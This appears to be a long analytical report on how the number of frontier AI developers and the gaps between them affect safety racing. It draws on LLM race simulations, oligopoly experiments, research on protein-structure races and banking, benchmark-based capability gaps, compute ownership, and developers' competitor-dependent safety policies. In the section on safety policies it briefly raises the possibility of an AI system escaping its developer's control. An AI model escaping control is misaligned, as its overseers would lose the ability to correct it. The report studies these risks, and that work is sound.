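Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as players joined. But Pham and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because adding players also changes the payoffs (see the bottom half of the table) and lengthens the prompt. When everyone is careful, each player gains a third of a point per round in a group of three but loses a fifth of a point in a group of five. Each combination of model, group size and maximum risk covers only ten races, and there were no matching two-player races to compare them with. The researchers also had not fixed a plan for a confirmatory test before looking at the results.

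If anything, the rules should make larger groups more reckless. Players who tie share the prize, so breaking a tie raises a player's winnings from 50 to 100 points in a pair and from 20 to 100 in a group of five. The two models didn't respond consistently, which could mean that the number of players matters little or that these models hadn't calculated the possible gain.

Position had no consistent effect in these groups either. With no personality described in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the falling-behind account. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the players who take more risks become the leaders, a sorting effect that also complicates the human data. The description of the executive mattered far more than rank.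 Among the models they tested with all six descriptions, moving from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points.

We can't infer from these results how AI companies would behave, but they do suggest caution about simulating a race with copies of one model. When the researchers sorted races into eleven common patterns of play, people produced examples of every pattern, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Six copies of one model differ very little, and if the danger depends on the least careful developer, the variation in care between developers matters as much as the average.

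### Markets with two to five firms

Economists have studied the effect of the number of competitors for much longer, in laboratory markets where people play firms. In a Cournot market, the kind Selten used in his cartel model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms earn more if they all hold back, but each can earn even more by producing extra while the others hold back. Pacing AI development poses a similar problem, with speed in place of output.

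Selten's subtitle called four firms few and six many. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) lowered both numbers in *Two are few and four are many*. They reviewed earlier experiments, but differences between these made group sizes hard to compare, so they also ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under a common set-up.

In the earlier cartel example, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms that collude perfectly produce 0.5 in total, however many there are. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, n firms produce n/(n + 1). Huck and colleagues looked for output between these two levels, which is a sign of tacit collusion. The middle columns below apply to this example, and the last column gives what they observed in their experiments.

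| Firms | Nash output | Extra profit if all hold back | Extra profit from cheating once | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.67 | 13% | 13% | Some collusion |
| Three | 0.75 | 33% | 33% | Usually near the Nash level |
| Four | 0.80 | 56% | 56% | At or above the Nash level |
| Five | 0.83 | 80% | 80% | At or above the Nash level |

Larger groups would gain the most from restraint, because unrestrained competition reduces their profits the most. With five firms, each would earn 80% more if all held back than in the Nash equilibrium. But a firm that then cheated for one round would earn another 80% in that round, and in the laboratory this temptation outweighed the gains from restraint. Markets of four and five firms were never collusive. They typically produced at least as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, so firms sometimes competed harder than their own interest required.

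Restraint could fail in larger groups even if the payoffs stayed favourable. A firm that holds back loses money if any other firm doesn't, so it has to trust all of them, and that gets harder with each added firm. Pauses in AI development have the same weakness. The theory of tacit collusion describes a separate problem, in which cheating becomes attractive because each firm's share of the prize shrinks as the group grows.

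Later work confirms the general pattern. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of the literature with two experiments on 368 people. Tacit collusion was lower with three firms than with two, and lower again with four. Earlier studies had not established the difference between three and four firms, but it appeared in the new experiments both when the firms were alike and when they were unequal.

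Some individual studies are less clear. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews them. In one, managers colluded more often in groups of two than in groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professionals may therefore differ from the usual laboratory participants, which matters for conclusions about chief executives.

More time helps two firms collude but doesn't seem to help four. Oligopoly experiments often last only a few dozen rounds, and one study found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash level.

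*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets in which firms set prices with and without being able to communicate. Communication raised profits for any number of firms, and it helped medium-sized groups most, perhaps because pairs can already coordinate without talking and large groups struggle even with it. The limit of two or three firms therefore applies to restraint without communication, and developers who can discuss a slowdown might sustain it in larger numbers.

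These experiments come closest of all the evidence here to isolating the effect of the number of developers, because the number of firms can change while the firms stay identical. They leave out the shared catastrophe, which would give each firm another reason to hold back, so restraint might last beyond three firms. They also leave out capabilities that a developer could gain by cheating and then keep, which would make restraint harder. The results are therefore good evidence that restraint gets harder with each added competitor, but they can't reliably establish the exact number at which it fails in AI.

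### Scientists who fear being second

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several laboratories often work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this field to study whether competition makes researchers hurry and whether hurrying lowers the quality of their work.

Quality is usually hard to compare across research projects, but the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records standard measures for each protein structure, such as its resolution and how well the model fits the experimental data. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, points out that scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces the X-rays they need, so Hill and Stein could see who was working on the same protein.

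Scientific projects that finish second are at a limited disadvantage. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, they are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist keeps improving a project until the benefit of more work no longer exceeds the risk of losing the race. Suppose another month would make a paper 3% more valuable, each rival has a 5% chance of publishing first during that month, and coming second reduces the paper's value by 21%. With one rival, the expected loss from waiting is about 1%, so the scientist keeps working. With four rivals, the chance that at least one publishes first is 19% and the expected loss is 3.9%, so the scientist publishes now. If second place were worth nothing, even one rival would make the expected loss 5%,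 and the scientist would publish now.

A field with many competitors and a mild penalty for losing can therefore be as rushed as one with two competitors where the winner takes everything.

Hill and Stein compared structures by their potential, meaning how important each looked before anyone had solved it, because crowded projects might be worse than uncrowded ones for reasons other than competition. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality, so the most valuable projects received the least careful work relative to what was possible.

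But important proteins may also be harder to measure, which alone could lower the quality of their structures. The researchers therefore looked at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. Many of them work at structural genomics centres, which exist to solve large numbers of structures and deposit them for others to use. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the gap in quality between important and less important structures would be as large for these scientists as for everyone else.

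Hill and Stein found that the pattern was weaker in this group. As an invented example, suppose important structures score 10 points below unimportant ones in ordinary laboratories and 4 points below in the comparison group. Difficulty could then explain 4 points, and the remaining 6 would be the effect of racing. The comparison understates this effect if scientists at the centres still care somewhat about priority, and overstates it if the centres have equipment or routines that suit difficult proteins.

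Hill and Stein estimate the cost of bringing the low-quality structures up to standard at 1.5 to 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Even the lower figure is large for one field of biology.

This study is the strongest evidence here that competition makes skilled people with careers at stake cut their work short. A developer deciding whether to spend two more months on testing faces a similar choice, and may also have to make it without knowing how close its rivals are. But more important work attracts more rivals and makes winning more valuable, so the study can't separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of a bigger prize. It also doesn't measure how far apart the competitors were.

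The quality of a protein structure is also an imperfect proxy for safety. A laboratory that produces a poor structure harms its own reputation, and another laboratory can measure the protein again later. When an AI developer skips a test, much of the harm may fall on other people, and there may be no chance to try again. Hill acknowledges that competition also benefits science by encouraging effort and getting discoveries published sooner.

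### Banks with more or less to lose

Banking is a closer match to AI development in one respect, because a bank's failure can hurt people who had no say in the risks it took. Economists have debated for decades whether competition makes banks more likely to fail, focusing on two opposing effects.

Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition leads banks to take more risks by reducing what they have to lose. A bank licence in a protected market is valuable because of the future profits it brings, and a bank that fails loses it. Suppose a gamble earns a bank an extra 2 million dollars but adds a 5% chance of failure. If the bank's future is worth 100 million, the expected loss is 5 million and the bank turns the gamble down. If new competitors cut the value of its future to 30 million, the expected loss falls to 1.5 million and the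 gamble becomes attractive. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured depositors don't demand higher interest from a bank that gambles.

Keeley tested the idea on American banks after regulators had gradually allowed more competition over several decades. Banks with more market power, which he inferred from a high market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. This is a correlation, and good management could produce both a high market value and low risk.

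John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. A bank's safety depends on the risks its borrowers take as well as the risks it chooses itself, which were Keeley's focus. Banks with little competition charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more have a reason to take bigger risks, since they keep the gains if a project succeeds and default if it fails.

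A borrower who needs 100 dollars might have a choice between two projects. The cautious one pays 120 dollars with a probability of 95%, and the risky one pays 127 dollars with a probability of 60%. Both pay nothing if they fail. At 5% interest, the borrower expects to keep 14.25 dollars from the cautious project and 13.20 from the risky one, and so chooses the cautious one. At 12%, the figures are 7.60 and 9.00, and the borrower chooses the risky one. Less competition between banks can therefore lead to more bankruptcies by raising interest rates, even if every bank wants to be careful.

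Empirical studies have not settled whether competition makes banks more or less stable. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others, they found an average effect close to zero. Two strong effects that cancel out could also produce this average, and the studies measure both competition and stability in many different ways.

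*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, by Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck (2022), uses a nineteenth-century natural experiment that gives cleaner evidence for one setting. American law required the founders of a national bank to put up 50,000 dollars of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and 100,000 dollars in a somewhat larger one. When a new census put a town above 6,000, new banks needed twice as much capital, while existing banks kept their old requirement. Towns just above and just below the threshold were otherwise much alike.

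Where entry was easier, banks lent more, but they also took more risk and were more likely to fail. The federal government did not yet insure deposits, so deposit insurance can't have caused the extra risk-taking. The result supports Keeley's side of the debate, at least for local banks in small towns.

The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. A company that expects large profits for decades has more to lose from a disaster than one whose profits competitors have already eroded, so a newcomer can weaken a company's motive for caution even if it never threatens to take the lead. The effect that Boyd and De Nicoló describe is harder to match to AI, but the few companies that own most of the computing power may come closest to producing it. If they charged developers high prices, the developers would keep less of the profit from a cautious plan and might have more reason to gamble.

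The number of banks in these studies varies much as the number of developers might, but the studies include nothing like a race in which a month's lead decides the winner. Banks also differ from AI developers in how well caution protects them. A careful bank can often survive the failure of a reckless neighbour, so its caution preserves the full value of its future, but a careful AI developer might not survive a catastrophe that a rival caused. If the developer expects a 70% chance that rivals will cause one whatever it does, a future worth 100 million dollars is worth only 30 million in expectation, which gives it the same reason to gamble as a bank that has lost profits to competition.

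## How many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are

In early December 2026, two or three companies lead AI development, and at least six others were within a year of the leaders when Epoch AI scored them in June. These companies are much closer in what their models can do than in the computing power they control. In a model or laboratory game, researchers choose how many players there are and how far apart they start, but for real companies they have to measure both. The results depend on the test, the date and how far behind a developer can be and still count.

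### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) can track the gap for long, because models eventually score near 100% on it and it can no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's overview) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the full method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

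Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

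Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from test scores alone. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models took both tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. At that rate, a model two points ahead can handle tasks about a third longer.

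### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times up to mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

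Those figures count models, and a developer can lead for longer than any of its models does. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025. Across the two models, OpenAI led for more than six months. A company with no rivals would also show a median stay of seven weeks if it released a better model every seven weeks. Rapid turnover is good evidence that the technology moves fast, but the size of the gap is better evidence of how close the rivals are.

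### Turning points into weeks

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

Seven weeks is how long the best score usually takes to rise by two points. It isn't a forecast of when Anthropic would catch up, because a follower that improves at the leader's pace would stay behind, and one with a better model almost ready could take the lead the next day.

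The conversion from points to time also depends on how fast the field is moving. Epoch AI estimates that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. At the earlier pace of 7.4 points a year (14 divided by 1.9), the same two points would equal 14 weeks.

The developer that leads on the general index can trail on a particular kind of work. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with a score of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Those three points put Anthropic about 11 weeks ahead. If the race is to automate AI research, much of which is programming, Anthropic might be leading even though it is second on the general index.

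### How many are close enough to count

Epoch AI scored models released by nine developers up to mid-June 2026 on the same scale. The last column converts each gap in points into time, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
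| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

A cut-off of one or three months gives two frontier developers, six months gives four, and twelve months gives nine. In the laboratory markets of Huck and colleagues, firms sometimes held back when there were two of them but never when there were four, so the cut-off determines which of those markets the AI industry resembles. Gan's calculations assume that developers are level with each other, which fits the top two in June much better than all nine.

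Meta is close to the six-month line, and which side it falls on depends on how the gap is measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.7, slightly above the score of Meta's Muse Spark, by 11 December 2025, more than six months before the end of June. Measuring the gap from that date, instead of converting points into months, puts Meta more than six months behind and leaves three developers within six months.

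The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 152.5 to 163.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the two models is probably more certain than this overlap suggests, because each interval describes a model's position relative to the two models whose scores are fixed. If the scale above 150 is stretched or squeezed, all the newest models move together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the current version of the index as a way to compare models directly and to estimate this uncertainty better.

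### The releases of November 2026

Three companies released flagship models within nine days in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). When Hong tried the two models on Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

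A second index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows where Google stands. It combines a different set of benchmarks, which change from version to version, so only scores from the same version are comparable. On version 5, Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

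OpenAI gained five points on this version in the roughly eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI is six to seven weeks behind Anthropic, and Google is about eleven weeks behind Anthropic. One pair of releases is a rough guide to the pace of the field, but it suggests that three developers are now within three months of each other, compared with two in June.

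On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI, which SpaceX had bought), Moonshot and Z.ai. The French developer Mistral was not in the top seven. About ten weeks later, Google ranked third. It was presumably working on Gemini 4 for at least part of the time it appeared to be behind.

The next group was more spread out. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, from 7 September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 and Meta's best model scored 48. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored higher than a smaller Z.ai model, which scored 42. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 36. Among the companies outside the present top three, Meta is closest to the leaders on both indices, and DeepSeek is well behind Moonshot and Z.ai.

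### Open-weight and Chinese models

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's previous study, from October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

Dividing an 8-point gap by a rate of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months, but this simple conversion can be quite inaccurate. One likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until November, when a new one scores 153. An open model that reaches 151 the following March is four months behind, because no closed model had reached 151 before November. If closed models had improved smoothly, they would have passed 151 earlier and the lag would be longer.

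An open-weight release affects the number of separate chances of an accident more than it affects the race to be first, because a capability that two or three companies control today may be available to thousands of groups a few months later. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, so the true lag between open-weight models and the frontier may be longer than four months.

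Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, although Alibaba keeps its best model closed. Since 2023, every model to top the ECI has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This average covers a longer period than the four-month lag for open-weight models, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

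### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 16 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and Anthropic had significantly less, though probably over 1 million.

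Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world total, but they also use chips for cloud customers and for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of Google's chips. These figures are approximate, partly because Epoch AI weights each chip by its advertised top speed, and chips with the same top speed can perform differently in practice.

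Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, with the five largest owners' share of the world total rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the chips it used.

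Google thus supplies a company whose models currently outrank its own. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. In principle, such investments could soften a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that receives nothing when a rival wins has an enmity of 1. If it owned a tenth of the rival, its enmity would fall to 0.9, and a leader 0.2 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.22 instead of 0.20. The effect is small, and it doesn't apply to the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither owns a large share of the other.

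The developers also depend on the same few chip suppliers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026. A shortage at one supplier could slow several developers at once. Some proposals for controlling AI are based on this dependence.

### What it costs to enter

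OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend 50 billion dollars on computing power in 2026 (clawdbytes, 2026), three times as much as in 2025. Few companies could match that for even one year, and a newcomer has no sales to pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

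Developers that follow the leader at a distance need much less computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored 149.7 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 it estimates for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. High costs limit how many companies can be level with the leader more than they limit how many can be within a year of it.

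A legal threshold based on computation can miss a developer fairly close behind the leader. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of the computation at which California's SB 53 applies, but the model was less than ten months behind the leader.

### Near-level models from unequal resources

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 ECI points apart. They would have been further apart if computing power alone determined capability. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI had at most 1.7 times as much as Anthropic. If a year of progress at the frontier took a fourfold increase in computing power and nothing else, OpenAI's lead would be at most ln 1.7/ln 4, or 0.38 of a year. That is about four and a half months, or five ECI points.

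Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners, but in June four of them were within ten months of the leader. They may use more chips than they own, because they can rent them. Better methods can also make up for fewer chips, and a follower saves effort when it already knows what works.

The concentration of chip ownership can be a poor guide to how hurried developers feel. A few companies dominate ownership, and Chinese developers have a very small share. But Anthropic matched the capability of a competitor that had much more computing power, and neither could spend six months on extra tests and be confident of staying ahead.

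The leaders could still pull away from the rest by amassing computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, their combined share grows by a third each year. It would double in under three years and reach about 80% within five, according to clawdbytes's summary of Epoch AI's analysis. Other companies would then have few chips left to help them catch up. The projection assumes that sales or investors can pay for five more years of such growth, and that Google and Meta don't claim a large share.

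### Whether a training run has a place

The number of owners doesn't determine the number of sites, because a developer with fast enough connections can divide a training run among several data centers. Training is easiest when the chips are close together, since they constantly exchange results. But reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is especially easy to divide, because distant sites can generate the attempts and send back only the results.

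Dividing a run among several buildings makes it harder to tie to one place, because an inspector in one building sees only part of the work and some of the other buildings may be in another country. But the buildings may still be large. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, about 0.67 kilowatts each, a run on 500,000 of them would need about 330 megawatts. If five sites shared it equally, each would use 67 megawatts, more than 1% of New York City's consumption. Fifty sites would use less than 7 megawatts each and would be much easier to miss among ordinary data centers.

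### When tests stop separating models

The capability figures are least informative at the top of the scale, where they matter most for judging near-parity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so a much better model could hardly score higher on any of them.

The ECI formula shows how much information this loses. On the original ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, models with ECI scores of 144.4 and 146.4 should get about 45% and 55%. Models at 164 and 166 should get 98.0% and 98.7%. Both pairs are two points apart on the ECI, but the second pair's benchmark results differ by less than one percentage point, which a few badly written questions could hide. Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, then refits the whole index,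 so the ECI scores of old models can also shift slightly.

The gap between developers also depends on test settings. Users can choose how much effort a model puts into a problem, and Fable 5.2 scored its 65 points at the maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's lead of six or seven weeks over OpenAI therefore disappears if buyers think the maximum setting costs too much.

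OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* also notes that the two models ran at different effort settings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but did badly on software engineering. When the gaps are this small, the choice of tasks can determine which developer ranks first.

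### Models that nobody outside has tested

Better benchmarks would not solve the largest problem, which is that companies keep new models in house for different lengths of time before outsiders can test them. If two developers improve at the same pace, the true lead is

public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose a company releases a model seven weeks before its rival releases a comparable one, and four weeks after finishing it. If the rival waits fourteen weeks between finishing its model and releasing it, the company's true lead is 7 + 4 − 14 = −3 weeks, so the rival is three weeks ahead. A developer that spends longer on safety tests looks further behind than it is, and its competitors may underestimate it.

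The companies' own statements show only part of how far apart they are. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement under its safety rules. An unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, so outsiders can't use them to tell how far Anthropic's newest model is from anyone else's.

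A measure that companies could report during training would help. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves and called on AI companies to adopt a common measure of how well a model predicts data. Such figures would be comparable only if every company used the same test data and kept it out of training, and an outsider would still have to check that each company was reporting on its best model. Without that check, rivals would have to trust each other's reports, and they would still see what the others were doing only after a delay, which makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

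## What developers do when a rival is close behind

OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that a few weeks' delay can change which of them has the better model, and each has to guess what the other has built but not released. Both have published rules on how cautious they will be when competitors are less careful. Many of the dates when they released or held back models are also public. Their motives are harder to establish, because an executive who explains a pause is also speaking to investors, customers and regulators.

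### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced this commitment with narrower ones, some of which depend on what competitors do.

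Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out two cases in which the company will delay a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

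Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. The more close competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one has weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards at each competitor, independently of the others. Its chance of finding such evidence at all of them is 64% with two competitors and 33% with five.

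These promises apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a point at which AI research by AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The appendix doesn't define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April update that it also remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

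Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. That problem would exist even if there were only one developer.

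In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

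A single careless competitor, even one behind OpenAI, can trigger OpenAI's clause, so each additional developer makes an adjustment more likely.

The check on overall risk limits developers less than it appears to when the danger is misuse. Once criminals can use a competitor's unguarded model, a second model with somewhat weaker safeguards may add little to what they can do. This reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because each company's system could escape whether or not another did.

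OpenAI has apparently never announced an adjustment under this clause. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still using the framework's risk levels in November 2026, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI responded to these ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to the same article. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its approach to specific legal obligations.

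Google DeepMind and Meta have made similar allowances. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor's public model already gave the same help, Meta's model presumably wouldn't be placed at that level.

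### Shorter tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation could explain much of the change, since a computer can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks. It is a less convincing explanation for spending less time looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The reports establish that testing got shorter, but even if OpenAI did cut useful tests, they don't establish that competitors were the reason.

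Testing less often can also allow more thorough tests. Anthropic used to require an evaluation of its models every three months. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones.

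### Bunched releases and late reports

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within nine days, which could be a coincidence. Suppose each company releases a flagship every eleven weeks, about the time between OpenAI's last two, and picks its date independently. The chance that all three dates fall within eight days of each other is then 3 × (8/77)², or about 3% per cycle, and the chance of at least one such cluster in a year is about 15%.

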